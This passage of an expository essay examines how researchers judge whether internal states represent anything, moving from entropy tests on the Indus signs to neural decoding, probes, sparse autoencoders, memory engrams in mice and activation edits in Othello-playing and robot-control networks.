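| Old Tamil poems | About 876,000 characters |
| Sumerian texts | About 10,300 signs |
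| A program in the computer language Fortran | 55,625 items of code |
| Human DNA | 1 million bases |
| Bacterial proteins | 374,986 amino acids |
| Artificial signs in random order | 10,000 lines of 20 signs |
| Artificial signs in rigid order | 10,000 lines of 20 signs |

The Indus signs fell between English words and English characters in predictability, and were closest to Sumerian and Old Tamil. They were more predictable than DNA or proteins and less predictable than Fortran. Rao and colleagues concluded that these results made it more likely that the signs represent language.

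The comparison with non-linguistic symbols was weak because it used no real emblems. Rao and colleagues modelled the random set on the Vinča signs of prehistoric southeastern Europe and the rigid set on the gods' symbols carved on Mesopotamian boundary stones, but they generated both sets themselves. With 417 signs, complete randomness must score about 6.03 nats and a fixed sequence must score 0. Any real set of emblems with some flexibility in its order would score in between.

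### Sproat's objection

The linguist Mark Liberman made a similar criticism within weeks, in the Language Log post *Conditional entropy and the Indus Script*. In 2010, Richard Sproat, who co-wrote the 2004 paper, showed that even signs in random order could have an intermediate score, as long as some were much more common than others.

The two-sign system shows why the score alone cannot distinguish order from unequal frequencies. Suppose someone draws signs at random, with a 75% chance of A and a 25% chance of B each time. Knowing the current sign doesn't help predict the next, but C is 0.81 bits, the same as in the system where each sign tends to differ from the one before.

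Shuffling the signs in a set of inscriptions tests whether they are ordered, because it raises the conditional entropy (the uncertainty about a sign given the one before it) of an ordered system but not of a random one. Nair (2026), in *How Non-Linguistic Is the Indus Sign System?*, applied this test to the Indus inscriptions. Their conditional entropy was 3.232 bits, against an average of 4.613 bits when Nair shuffled the signs within each inscription, and none of 1,000 shuffles scored as low as the originals. This is strong evidence that the signs are ordered, but Nair acknowledges that a well-structured set of emblems could be ordered too.

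After comparing written languages with non-linguistic symbol systems, Sproat proposed a different measure in 2014, the share of repeated signs in a text that stand side by side. In writing, repeats tend to be scattered, like the three *a*'s in "banana", and Sproat's rule classed a system as linguistic if the share was below 0.10. Raghavendra (2026), in *On the Non-Specificity of Statistical Measures Used in Script Decipherment*, reproduced the Indus result of 23 out of 40, or 0.575. This is far above the cutoff, so the rule classes the Indus signs as non-linguistic, but 40 repeats is a small sample. Tallies could also inflate the share in real writing. Linear B, which records Greek, writes the number 3 as three strokes in a row.

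Rao and colleagues disputed Sproat's comparison in 2015, and Sproat replied the same year. Rao and colleagues' more general defence is that they never offered entropy as proof. In *Block Entropy Analysis*, which extends the method to longer runs of signs, Rao says that similar entropy alone is not enough to show that the signs encode language.

How strongly an intermediate score supports language depends on how many emblem systems also score in that range. Suppose 95% of languages and 5% of emblem systems do. An intermediate score would then multiply the odds that a script encodes language by 19. If 80% of emblem systems scored there too, it would multiply them by only about 1.2. Raghavendra found no study that had measured a broad enough range of non-linguistic systems to show which percentage is closer to the truth.

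### An invented system that looks like writing

Raghavendra also built a counterexample called SIGIL, a computer-generated set of 3,000 inscriptions from an imaginary bureaucracy, with an average length of 4.6 signs. The signs stand for gods, guilds, ranks and goods, and none stands for a sound or a word. The inscriptions therefore all have a meaning without recording a language.

SIGIL's conditional entropy was 3.61 nats, between the values for English characters (2.42) and English words (3.92). Like the Indus inscriptions, it used a wider range of signs at the beginnings of texts than at the ends. One method classified SIGIL as "writing: syllables". Other researchers had used that method to argue that the carved symbols of the Picts, in early medieval Scotland, were writing. But Sproat's measure correctly classified SIGIL as non-linguistic, with a score of 0.646.

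SIGIL shows that a system can pass these tests without recording a language. Raghavendra designed it with the published Indus statistics in mind, however, so its success doesn't show that such systems were common in the ancient world.

Raghavendra then "deciphered" SIGIL with a program that searched for ways to assign letters to the signs so that each inscription would break up into dictionary words. It found English words for 83% of the inscriptions, Sanskrit for 88% and Tamil for 68%. On inscriptions not used in the search, coverage fell to 74%, 61% and 44%, still far above the 6% to 9% that random assignments achieved. In a more permissive Sanskrit version, six separate searches each found readings for over 93% of the inscriptions but agreed on the values of only 9% of the signs. Ventris's reading had much better support, because he took his values from a table in which the signs constrained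 one another, and those values then produced a word on a new tablet that matched the drawing beside it.

### From order to language

Kober's evidence was also broadly statistical, but it was more specific than an entropy score. An emblem system might add one sign for a man and another for a woman, producing ABCD and ABCE. It would need a further convention to change C to X whenever the last sign was dropped, giving ABX, and to do so in word after word. Inflected words in a syllabic script produce this pattern without any extra convention. Such a pattern can make it likely that a script records a language before anyone can read it, but it is hard to find in inscriptions of only four or five signs.

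Order within the marks is much weaker evidence that they are symbols at all. DNA is ordered too, and Rao and colleagues used it as an example of a non-linguistic system. For Linear B, scholars relied on the drawings and on sums that added up. For the Indus signs, they rely largely on the seals and tablets that carry them, since people elsewhere used such objects to mark ownership and authority. A researcher who finds an ordered but unreadable pattern in a brain or a neural network has no seal or drawing to go by and must look for another connection between the pattern and the world.

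## What decoding an internal state shows

Decoding is the most common way of connecting an internal state to something in the world. A researcher records the state on many occasions, notes what was happening outside the system each time, and trains a statistical model to predict the outside events from the state. If the model predicts them better than chance on new occasions, the state carries information about those events. Many researchers go further and conclude that the state represents them.

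A decoder can succeed by using information that the system does not use, and it can fail on a state that the system reads easily. An opaque representation is therefore not just one that nobody has decoded yet.

### Decoding a brain scan

In *Decoding the Brain*, Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017) explain the method with an imaginary experiment. People in a scanner look at striped patterns tilted left or right. The scanner measures blood oxygen in small blocks of tissue called voxels.

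1. The researchers choose a region, such as the primary visual cortex (V1), and note how strongly each voxel responded on each trial. If the region has 200 voxels, each trial yields a list of 200 numbers.
2. They set some trials aside and use the rest to train a *linear classifier*. The classifier multiplies each voxel's response by a weight, adds up the results, and answers "left" or "right" depending on whether the total is above a threshold. Training adjusts the weights until the answers are as accurate as possible.
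3. They test the classifier on the trials they set aside.
4. They repeat the process with different trials set aside and average the scores. Guessing would be right half the time, so an average reliably above 50% shows that the responses carry information about the tilt.

Decoding can detect patterns that an average would hide. If half the voxels in a brain region respond more to left tilts and the other half more to right tilts, the region's average response may be the same for both. In a 2001 study, James Haxby and colleagues could tell when people were looking at faces from activity in their visual areas, even after leaving out the area best known for responding to faces.

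### The decoder's dictum

Ritchie and colleagues use the term *decoder's dictum* for the principle that decoding information from neural activity is strong evidence that the activity represents that information. They find the principle in many studies and reviews and argue that it is false.

The case for the dictum, like Level 2's linear decoder, rests on the assumption that the next stage of the brain can add up weighted signals. If it can, any information that a linear classifier extracts is in a form that the brain can use. Defenders of the dictum distrust more powerful classifiers because these might extract information that no neuron could.

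Ritchie and colleagues reply that even linear classifiers are "informationally greedy", meaning that they will use any difference between the two conditions, whether or not the brain uses it. Their main example is V1, where neuroscientists know from other evidence that neurons represent tilt. Neurons that respond most strongly to similar tilts sit together in columns, on a scale of about 2 millimetres in people. A typical voxel is wider than that, so it should blend several columns and lose the information about tilt. Yet classifiers decode tilt from V1 easily, and researchers disagree about how.

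The classifier may succeed because some voxels happen to contain slightly more of one kind of column than another, or because parts of V1 respond more strongly to lines that point towards the centre of gaze. It may also be detecting the edges of the striped patch rather than the stripes. In each case, it would give the right answer by using a by-product of how the scanner samples the brain or how the experimenters drew the picture. So although V1 does represent tilt, the classifier's success doesn't show this.

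The dictum can also point to the wrong brain area. Most neurons in V5/MT+ respond to the direction of motion, compared with fewer than half in V1. But when Kiley Seymour and colleagues decoded motion from brain scans, their classifier was right 86% of the time with V1 and only 65% with V5/MT+. Ranking areas by classifier accuracy would therefore suggest that V1 was the brain's main motion area.

Comparing the decoder's results with people's behaviour provides better evidence. In a 2007 study, Mark Williams and colleagues asked people to sort shapes into categories in a scanner. A classifier could decode the category from early visual areas and from a later one, the lateral occipital complex. The category was easier to decode when people answered correctly, but only in the lateral occipital complex, which suggests that their answers depended on that area. Ritchie and colleagues still don't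 think this is enough, because the information in an area can correlate with the information that guides behaviour without guiding behaviour itself.

They prefer tests in which the arrangement of the patterns predicts behaviour in detail. For example, if the brain separates categories roughly where the classifier does, pictures whose patterns lie far from that boundary should be easy to sort. Ritchie and Thomas Carlson found that people did respond faster to such pictures. This result is harder to dismiss as a by-product, because a classifier trained only on categories is given no information about response times.

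### One pattern, two labels

A decoder could use the same signal that the brain uses and still leave it uncertain what that signal represents. In *Multivariate pattern analysis and the search for neural representations*, Gessell, Geib and De Brigard imagine a neuroscientist who trains a classifier on brain scans to tell whether a person was looking at a picture of a living or a non-living thing, but dies before publishing the result. A colleague finds the scans and the pictures but not the notes. She notices that the pictures divide into small things and large things, and trains a classifier to tell those apart. It works just as well, because all the living things in the set happened to be small and all the non-living things large. The same brain patterns therefore seem to represent either "living" or "small", depending on which classifier is used.

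A new experiment with elephants and teaspoons would separate these two hypotheses. Gessell and colleagues accept this but reply that some other category will always fit the new data too, and compare the problem to Quine's argument about conflicting translations. Their reply is a weak objection to any particular study, because it applies to all evidence about meaning, and each new experiment does rule out a rival hypothesis. However, experimenters can only rule out rivals that someone has thought of. If a state is opaque because people lack the right category for it, better-chosen pictures may never reveal what it represents.

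Gessell and colleagues also point out that most classifiers can only assign labels from a fixed list. Suppose the best way to tell dogs from cats in the training data is that dogs are friendly and cats are aloof. The classifier will label a friendly-looking teddy bear "dog" with high confidence. It will label a rabbit that is equally friendly and aloof with low confidence, even though the rabbit has much more in common with both animals than the teddy bear does. A decoder's confidence is therefore a poor guide to whether any of its labels is right.

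### Four desiderata

*Desiderata of evidence for representation in neuroscience* (Pohl, Walker and colleagues, 2024), the paper that Krakauer and Ramsey criticise, describes what neuroscientists look for when they claim that a response represents a feature. It expresses most of these criteria with three quantities from information theory. *Entropy*, H(x), is the amount of uncertainty about x, which is 1 bit for a fair coin toss. *Conditional entropy*, H(x|y), used earlier for the Indus signs, is the uncertainty about x that remains for someone who knows y. *Mutual information*, I(x;y) = H(x) − H(x|y), is how much knowing y reduces uncertainty about x.

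Let *s* be the feature, *r* the internal response, *n* some other feature, and *b* a piece of behaviour.

- **Sensitivity** is I(s;r) / H(s), the share of the uncertainty about the feature that the response removes.
- **Specificity** is I(s;r) / H(r), the share of the variation in the response that the feature accounts for.
- **Invariance** is 1 − I(n;r|s) / H(r|s). It is 1 if, once the feature is fixed, the response does not depend on *n* at all.
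- **Functionality** means that later processes use the response as a source of information about the feature, typically by producing behaviour *b* that depends on *s*.

Pohl and colleagues illustrate these with the ripeness of apples. To put numbers on the example, suppose a neuron fires 10 times a second for unripe green apples, 20 for unripe red ones, 30 for ripe green ones and 40 for ripe red ones, and that all four kinds are equally common. There is 1 bit of uncertainty about ripeness and 2 bits about the firing rate. Knowing the rate removes all uncertainty about ripeness, so the mutual information is 1 bit. Sensitivity is therefore 1, and specificity is ½. Among equally ripe apples, 1 bit of variation in the firing rate remains, and colour accounts for all of it, so the neuron's invariance to colour is 0.

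Now suppose the rate varies randomly between 10 and 20 for unripe apples, and between 30 and 40 for ripe ones. Sensitivity and specificity are the same as before, but invariance to colour is 1. The neuron now responds noisily to ripeness, whereas before it responded to both ripeness and colour.

Functionality is causal, so the most direct test is to change the neuron's response and see what happens. An animal's mistakes can also provide indirect evidence. If the animal sometimes eats unripe apples, and the neuron fires faster on those occasions, the animal may be relying on the neuron.

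These scores depend on the apples in the experiment. The dead neuroscientist's problem recurs if every ripe apple is red and every unripe one is green, because a neuron that responds only to colour will then score 1 for both sensitivity and specificity to ripeness.

A more serious difficulty for opaque representations is that all four desiderata refer to *s*, so testing them requires a candidate feature. Without one, a researcher can still measure how much the state varies and whether changing it alters behaviour. But random noise also varies, and a state can mediate behaviour without representing anything. The researcher could try many candidates, but this can produce false discoveries. With 20 irrelevant features and a 5% chance of a false positive for each, there is about a 64% chance that at least one will appear to be decodable. Any match found this way needs confirmation on new data.

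### When decoding fails

A state may represent a feature even if a good decoder cannot find it. Julien Dubois and colleagues (2015) tried to decode faces from scans of macaque brain areas in which other researchers had recorded from single neurons. The classifier could identify which way a face was pointing. In the areas nearest the front of the brain, it could not identify whose face it was, even though individual neurons there distinguish strongly between faces.

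Scans are coarse, which may explain such failures. Gessell and colleagues calculate that a voxel 3 millimetres across contains about 630,000 neurons. If half of them respond to one face and half to another, the voxel's total response could be the same for both. A decoder may also fail because it is unsuited to the code, or because the experimenters chose unsuitable pictures. For example, an area that responds to living things might do so only when they move.

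According to one theory, people can hold something in working memory without any sustained neural activity. Its supporters cited as evidence that classifiers could not decode the remembered item. Gessell and colleagues don't reject the theory, but they think a failed classifier is too little evidence to support it.

Pohl and colleagues point out that a decoder's average error, measured as the expected value of −log p(s|r) using the decoder's own probabilities, can never be smaller than the true conditional entropy H(s|r), so a decoder can only set a lower limit on the mutual information. If it does better than chance on enough new data, r contains information about s, but if it does no better than chance, the information may still be there in a form the decoder can't use.

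### What a reader can extract

Occasionally one can prove that decoding must fail. In the lever device, if the lever is up half the time, there is 1 bit of uncertainty about its position. The stored bit is independent of the lever, so reading it leaves the full 1 bit of uncertainty, and the mutual information is 1 − 1 = 0 bits in all four versions. No decoder could recover the lever's position from the stored bit alone.

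The key alone also carries 0 bits about the lever, but the stored bit and the key together carry 1 bit in versions (a), (b) and (d), and 0 in version (c). A researcher who tested each part of the device separately would find no information about the lever in any version. In the three versions with a scrambled bit, the pair has a sensitivity of 1 but a specificity of only ½, because only 1 of the 2 bits of information it contains is about the lever. Pohl and colleagues suggest replacing a response with its relevant aspect. Here that is whether the two bits match, which has a specificity of 1.

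A researcher who has both the stored bit and the key could still miss the lever's position by using a linear decoder, the most common kind. The lever is up when the two bits differ. Neither bit is more often 1 when the lever is up, so a linear model that outputs probabilities can do no better than predict 50% every day. A decoder that could compare the two bits would always be right.

With longer messages, a pattern can carry a great deal of information that nobody can extract. Suppose a computer generates a random message of 1,000 bits. It also picks a random 128-bit key, uses a standard encryption program to expand the key into a stream of 1,000 bits, and scrambles each bit of the message with one bit of the stream, as the lever device does with its key. If every key produces a different stream, the mutual information between the message and the result is

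1,000 − 128 = 872 bits.

Someone who has the scrambled result knows that the message is one of 2¹²⁸ possibilities, one for each key, rather than one of 2¹⁰⁰⁰. But using this knowledge would require working through the keys, and a machine that tried a billion billion of them every second would need about 11 trillion years. Unless the encryption program has a flaw, a reader with realistic computing power can't distinguish the result from 1,000 coin tosses and can predict the message no better than by guessing.

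Xu and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information under Computational Constraints*, proposed a measure that takes the reader's abilities into account. They begin with a set V of the prediction methods available to the reader. The usable information that *r* provides about *s* is

I_V(r → s) = H_V(s) − H_V(s|r).

Here H_V(s|r) is the lowest average error, the expected value of −log p(s|r), that any method in V can achieve when given *r*, and H_V(s) is the lowest without *r*. If V includes every possible method, usable information equals mutual information. If V includes only methods that run in a realistic time, the scrambled message provides essentially 0 bits without the key and all 1,000 with it. In the lever device, the stored bit and key together provide 0 bits to linear models and 1 bit to a reader who can compare them.

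Processing can never increase the mutual information between a signal and its source, but it can increase the usable information, as it does when a computer decrypts a file. Vision seems to make the retina's tangled output more usable in a similar way. *Probing Artificial Neural Networks* (Ivanova, Hewitt and Zaslavsky, 2021) describes a problem that neuroscientists call "decoding from the retina". An unlimited decoder could identify a chair from the retina's output, but that would not mean the retina recognises chairs.

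Usable information makes precise the idea that a state may be readable to one observer and not to another, and it corresponds closely to Level 2 of the standards for representation. But researchers still have to choose V. They often choose linear methods, though Ivanova and colleagues object that many neurons and most network layers do something more complicated than weighted addition. Pohl and colleagues likewise think that researchers have to discover how complex the brain's codes are, not assume it. Researchers also have to supply a candidate *s*, so they can use the measure to find out how readable the lever's position is, but not to find out that they should look for a lever.

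### Probes and control tasks

Decoding works in much the same way in artificial networks, where researchers call the decoder a probe. To find out whether a layer of a language model distinguishes nouns from verbs, a researcher runs labelled sentences through the model and records the layer's activation *h* at each word. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write a linear probe as

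ŷ = g(Wh + b).

The probe learns W, a table of weights, and b, a list of constants, and g turns the totals into probabilities for each label. The researcher trains the probe on some of the sentences, tests it on others, and can repeat the procedure at every layer.

A researcher can record every activation in a neural network exactly, whereas a voxel in a brain scan blends the activity of thousands of neurons. But probes, like the classifiers used on brain scans, can pick up information that the system doesn't use. In Huang and Chang's network that counted shapes, a probe could recover the count from places that no longer affected the network's answer. Ivanova and colleagues cite an experiment by Abhilasha Ravichander and others, who added a property at random to half of the inputs in an artificial dataset. Probes could decode the property even though it was useless for the network's task.

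A powerful probe may also learn the answers itself. If it learns that one activation usually goes with "dog" and that "dog" is a noun, and does the same for other words, it could label nouns correctly even if nothing in the network grouped nouns together.

In 2019, John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed *control tasks* to detect this. They gave each word an arbitrary label and used it every time the word appeared, so that "dog" might always be a 7 and "run" always a 3. Nothing in the language connects words with these labels, so a probe can only succeed by memorising them. Hewitt and Liang defined a probe's *selectivity* as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. For example, a probe that scored 95% on parts of speech and 90% on arbitrary labels would have a selectivity of only 5 percentage points, and we could learn little about the network from its high score.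 A simpler probe that scored 94% and 50% would have a selectivity of 44 points.

High selectivity, which Barez and colleagues treat as a sign that the network's activations really encode a property, is not enough on its own. As they note, a probe may be detecting something that merely correlates with the property, such as how common a word is. Comparing the probe's performance with its performance on arbitrary labels doesn't rule that out. They recommend training the same probe on random activations for comparison, and describe a method by Elena Voita and Ivan Titov that accounts for how complex a probe must be to extract the property. This method measures how easily the information can be extracted, which is more relevant to a consumer inside the network than whether it can be extracted at all.

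### Readable features in random networks

A probe looks for a property that the researcher has already named. *Sparse autoencoders* seem to avoid this limitation. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rebuild another network's activations by adding up a few items from a very long list:

x ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + z₃d₃ + …

Each *d* is a direction in the space of activations, and each *z* is a strength. On any given input, most of the strengths are zero. The items on the list are called latents, and researchers hope each one corresponds to a single feature that the network uses.

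People can't label tens of thousands of latents by hand, so a language model usually does it. It reads the passages in which a latent is most active and writes a description, such as "words for measurements". Then a language model uses the description to predict where else the latent will be active. If the predictions are accurate, researchers count the latent as interpretable.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied this procedure to networks that had learned nothing. They used the Pythia language models, which have 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). In some versions, they replaced the parameters with random numbers with the same mean and variance. In another, they used the models as they were before training. As a control, they gave a trained model a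 new random vector each time a word occurred, so no word had a consistent input vector. They scored 100 randomly chosen latents for each autoencoder.

In the largest model, the scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped, and the control scored close to chance. In the smallest model, the randomised versions did noticeably worse than the trained one.

The descriptions of latents in the random networks may have been accurate. In an untrained network, the word "Tuesday" starts as the same vector each time, and the random parameters transform that vector consistently. An autoencoder can therefore find a latent that responds to "Tuesday", and a language model can describe it accurately. At Level 1, the network's activations represent the word, but no training has adapted the network to use that information.

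Heap and colleagues did find a difference when they measured how many different words activated each latent. In the randomised networks, latents in every layer tended to respond to only one or a few words. In the trained networks, latents in later layers responded to a wider range of words, as expected if they represented more abstract features. Heap and colleagues therefore claim only that a high average score cannot show that autoencoders have found something of interest in a trained network, not that they find nothing of interest there. They also mention two earlier studies with different results. Trenton Bricken and colleagues found in 2023 that automated scores did distinguish trained from random single-layer networks. Adam Karvonen and colleagues found that autoencoders extracted much more structure from trained chess-playing networks than from random ones. Heap and colleagues suggest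 that chess differs from language because useful concepts in chess need not be rare, whereas most words are rare.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomised parts of the autoencoder instead of the network. They first tested autoencoders on artificial activations built from 3,200 known features, about 20 of which were active at a time. When some features were much more common than others, four leading autoencoder designs each accounted for about 71% of the variation in the activations. Yet three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, nearly all of them common ones, and the fourth recovered 43%. An autoencoder can therefore reconstruct activations fairly well without recovering most of the features they were built from.

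The researchers then compared ordinary autoencoders with partly random ones on activations from real language models. The partly random ones scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for the ordinary ones. They scored 0.69 against 0.72 when the researchers used a single latent to identify a topic or sentiment, and 0.73 against 0.72 when they used latents to edit facts in the model.

These autoencoders were less random than the comparison suggests. The closest matches in rebuilding activations and editing facts came from a version whose directions started at random but could move during training, as long as each kept a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point. Each direction could therefore turn by up to 37 degrees, which in a space with thousands of dimensions is enough to reach a similarity of about 0.6 with almost any feature the autoencoder needs to find. When Korznikov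 and colleagues fixed the directions, the score for editing fell to about 0.6, and the share of variation the autoencoder explained fell from 0.85 to 0.58. The score for identifying topics and sentiments hardly changed, probably because a list of more than 70,000 latents will include some that match a topic by chance. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate autoencoders, not as a verdict on the autoencoders themselves.

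Barez and colleagues report that when researchers train the same autoencoder twice on the same data from different random starting points, often fewer than half of the latents match. Common, clear features tend to reappear, while rare ones vary. A latent that appears in only one run may be a real feature that the other run missed, or it may come from one of many equally good ways to divide up the activations.

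Automated descriptions are also limited as a way to find opaque representations, because they favour latents that a language model can put into words. Suppose a latent responded consistently to something that neither people nor the language model had a concept for. Any description would predict its activity badly, so the latent would get the same low score as one that responded at random.

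## What changing an internal state shows

An experimenter who can change the lever device's stored bit can test whether the device uses it without being able to read it. Suppose she runs the device twice from noon, with every coin landing the same way both times, and flips the stored bit before six o'clock in the second run. The second run opens the other door only in version (a), where the device unscrambles the bit to set the door. This change shows her that the device in (a) depends on the bit, even if she has no key and has never noticed the lever.

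A fifth version, (e), ignores the lever. At noon it tosses a coin and stores the result as a bit, and at six it opens the left door if the bit is 1 and the right door if it is 0. Flipping the bit always changes which door opens, just as in (a), but the bit has no connection with anything outside the device. If the bit counted as a representation because it could be called an instruction to open a door, every cause of the device's behaviour would count as one too.

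To tell (a) from (e), the experimenter has to compare the door with the lever. In (a), the door follows the lever when she leaves the bit alone and does the opposite when she flips it. In (e), the door has no relation to the lever in either case. If she didn't know that the lever mattered, the two versions would look the same to her.

### Memories that only light could reach

In 2015, Susumu Tonegawa's laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology reported that it could reactivate memories that mice seemed to have lost. The method relies on *c-fos*, a gene that brain cells switch on when they are active. *How Does the Sparse Memory “Engram” Neurons Encode the Memory* (2016) explains how researchers link an artificial gene to *c-fos*, so that active cells also make a protein that lets blue light control them. The drug doxycycline blocks this labelling, so researchers choose when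 it happens by adding the drug to the mice's food or removing it.

The main experiment took four days:

1. The researchers took the mice off doxycycline for about a day and then gave them electric shocks in a box. This labelled cells that were active at the time in the dentate gyrus, part of the hippocampus.
2. Immediately afterwards, they injected some of the mice with anisomycin, which stops cells from making proteins and disrupts the formation of lasting memories. The dose was too low to prevent the labelling. The other mice received salt water.
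3. The next day, they returned the mice to the box. Frightened mice freeze. The salt-water group froze, but the anisomycin group froze much less, which indicated amnesia.
4. A day later, they put the mice in a different box and shone blue light into the dentate gyrus at intervals. Both groups froze when the light was on and not when it was off, and they froze about equally.
5. On the last day, they tested the mice in the first box again without the light. The anisomycin group still had amnesia.

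Two tests suggest that the light revived a memory rather than causing freezing directly. In the first, mice that went through the same procedure without shocks did not freeze under the light. In the second, the researchers labelled cells while mice explored a harmless box, gave some of the mice anisomycin, and later lit those cells while shocking the mice elsewhere. Both the treated and untreated mice then froze in the harmless box but not in a different one. If the cells had merely triggered freezing, the mice would have had no reason to fear that box in particular.

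Roy, Muralidhar and colleagues (2017), in *Silent memory engrams as the basis for retrograde amnesia*, called such a memory trace a "silent engram" because light can activate it but natural reminders cannot. They found that light still brought the memory back eight days after the shocks, though amnesic mice froze only at 50% or more of the laser's power, while normal mice froze at 25%.

Roy and colleagues also made labelled cells produce extra PAK1, a protein that increases the number of spines, the tiny outgrowths where a cell receives signals. Amnesic mice then recovered the memory in response to natural reminders. The box itself could now trigger the memory, so this experiment gives better evidence than the one with light that the cells had kept information about the box.

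The researchers knew what the cells represented without decoding their activity, because they had labelled the cells during a known experience. A silent engram is therefore not opaque to the people who labelled it. If they had found the same cells in an animal with an unknown past, activating the cells with light would have shown only that they could cause freezing.

Freezing is a crude measure of memory. *From Engrams to Pathologies of the Brain* (2017) lists many brain areas where stimulation makes rodents freeze, and notes that the activity may or may not contain a memory. Some later studies measured other behaviour. In *Natural forgetting reversibly modulates engram expression* (2024), mice that remembered an object spent more time exploring a new one, but when the researchers silenced the labelled cells, the mice explored both equally. In *Restoring access to long-term social recognition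 memories disrupted by sleep deprivation* (2026), shining light on labelled cells restored mice's memory of other mice.

Light can also bring back memories that animals have lost naturally rather than through a drug. Mice normally forget what happened to them in infancy. *Immune activation state modulates infant engram expression across development* (2023) describes mice that received shocks at 17 days old and froze at 63 days old when researchers shone light on the cells labelled in infancy. Mice that had been in the same box without shocks did not freeze.

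### Where the memory is

These experiments show what a memory contains better than they show what physically stores it. Shining light on a labelled cell affects the whole cell, including its connections and the molecules inside it, and any of these might hold the memory. *Engram cell vulnerability in neurodegeneration* (2026) adds that the light also changes the behaviour of nearby cells.

Roy and colleagues favour the connections between cells. The amnesic mice's labelled cells had lost the stronger synapses and extra spines that normally follow learning, but they were still connected to labelled cells in other areas. When the researchers used a toxin to block the labelled cells' signals to the next part of the hippocampus, light no longer brought the memory back. Light still worked when they blocked signals into the dentate gyrus.

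The toxin experiment is weaker evidence than the surviving connections, because a memory stored in molecules inside the cells would also need a route out of them to affect behavior. Ordinary recall did not require the blocked route. Mice that had not received anisomycin still froze normally in the original box when the route was blocked, probably because signals could reach the next area directly.

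Mace argues in *Vehicle Indeterminacy in Memory Neuroscience* that two such problems are widespread. First, researchers have no principled way to say where a vehicle begins and ends, so if they add a few neurons to a labelled group, they may have a better approximation of the same vehicle or a different vehicle. Second, molecules, synapses and groups of cells are rival candidates for the vehicle, and interventions in a living brain usually change several of them at once. Scientists would normally resolve this uncertainty by finding the same thing with different methods, but to do that they need to know what to look for.

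*Deconstruction of a memory engram reveals distinct ensembles recruited at learning* (2026) separately labelled hippocampal cells that were active while mice received shocks and cells that were active while the mice froze. The two groups hardly overlapped, yet activating either one brought back the fear memory. According to the study's 2025 preprint, neither group was significantly more active than other cells during ordinary recall. So an artificial stimulus can trigger a memory through cells that do not stand out when the animal remembers on its own.

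Mace describes these as gaps in knowledge and does not claim that memories have no definite vehicle. Researchers may know that a memory is about a particular box without knowing which physical thing represents the box. This is the reverse of the difficulty with an opaque representation.

### A flash that reveals a memory

Psychologists have also used interventions to look for hidden memories in people. In *Dynamic hidden states underlying working-memory-guided behavior*, Wolff, Jochim and colleagues (2017) studied working memory, which holds information for a few seconds while someone uses it. Participants memorised the tilt of patterns while electrodes on the scalp recorded their brain activity. When participants had to remember one pattern for later while attending to another, a decoder could not reliably find the unattended pattern in the recordings until after a bright, irrelevant flash.

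Wolff and colleagues compared the flash to sonar, in which a standard pulse produces different echoes from different surfaces. They proposed that the brain had stored the unattended pattern in temporary changes to its synapses instead of in continuing activity, and that those changes shaped its response to the flash. After a cue to forget a pattern, the flash no longer revealed it. The hidden states also predicted how well people remembered.

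Barbosa, Lozano-Soldevilla and Compte (2021), in *Pinging the brain with visual impulses reveals electrically active, not activity-silent, working memories*, reanalysed the same recordings. They measured the strength of alpha waves, which repeat about ten times a second, instead of the raw voltage, and a decoder could then find the unattended pattern throughout the delay, before any flash. The raw voltage also contained some trace of the pattern. Decoding from it just missed the usual threshold for significance when they pooled all the trials (p = 0.06), but they could detect the pattern immediately before the flash in the sessions where decoding generally worked best (p = 0.039).

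Barbosa and colleagues suggest that the flash made an existing signal easier to detect, either by strengthening it or by reducing random variation between trials. This variation did decrease after the flash. In their simulation of memories stored only in synapses, it increased, because the stimulus revived the memory on only some trials. A magnetic pulse applied to the head increased the variation in real recordings, so the researchers allow that the pulse might reach memories stored this way. They caution that small changes in the position of the magnetic coil could also increase the variation.

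The 2021 paper reported that the flash helped only in sessions where the decoder could already find a continuous trace, but a 2022 correction withdrew the graph behind this claim because it could not be interpreted. In *Maintenance of color memoranda in activity-quiescent working memory states* (2024), a flash revealed an unattended colour although alpha waves contained no sustained trace of it. Karabay, Wolff and colleagues (2025), in *Behaviorally Irrelevant Feature Matching Increases Neural and Behavioral Working Memory Readout*, say both explanations are still possible.

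Barbosa and colleagues' alpha-wave result matters more for opaque representations, because it came from recordings in which an earlier decoder had found almost nothing. A state that seems silent may be readable with a different analysis. The flash does not affect how well people remember, so it does not show whether the brain uses the state.

### Editing a game board

Researchers can intervene much more precisely in an artificial network, because they can set any activation to any value and run the same input again. In 2023, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network on lists of moves from Othello games, without giving it the board. In Othello, each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. Whether a move is legal therefore depends on the colours of the discs already on the board.

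The researchers first trained probes to determine from the network's activations whether each square was black, white or empty. They then changed the activations so that the probe for one square would output, for example, white instead of black. The moves the network then predicted fitted the edited board better than the real one. This is much stronger evidence than decoding alone, because editing the activations changed the predictions in the way that changing the board would.

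A successful edit does not guarantee that researchers have described the content correctly. Neel Nanda and colleagues later found that linear probes worked much better when they classified Othello discs as the current player's or the opponent's instead of black or white. Anyone who knows whose turn it is can translate between the two descriptions, so an edit that turns a black disc white also changes whose disc it is. The original edits had worked even though they used a less natural description of what the network represented.

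### A signal that does not steer

Later researchers have separated the steps of the Othello experiment more carefully. Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations*, studied π0.5, a model that controls a robot arm using camera images and a written instruction. They define three properties that a feature can have, and give the example of the height of whichever object the robot has to pick up:

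- **Weak decodability:** a probe can predict the feature on new examples similar to those in its training data. It might do this by always reporting the height of a red mug, if the mug was the target in every example.
- **Strong decodability:** the same probe remains accurate when researchers change the part of the input that determines the feature. If the instruction changes from "red mug" to "blue bowl", the probe must report the height of the bowl.
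- **Steerability:** if researchers change the activations so that the probe reports a different height, the robot moves as if the object were at that height.

To test steerability, they use the probe's own weights. If *z* is the activation, *w* the list of weights, *ζ* the true value of the feature and *ζ′* the value they want the probe to report, the new activation is

*z′* = *z* + ((*ζ′* − *ζ*) / ‖*w*‖²) *w*.

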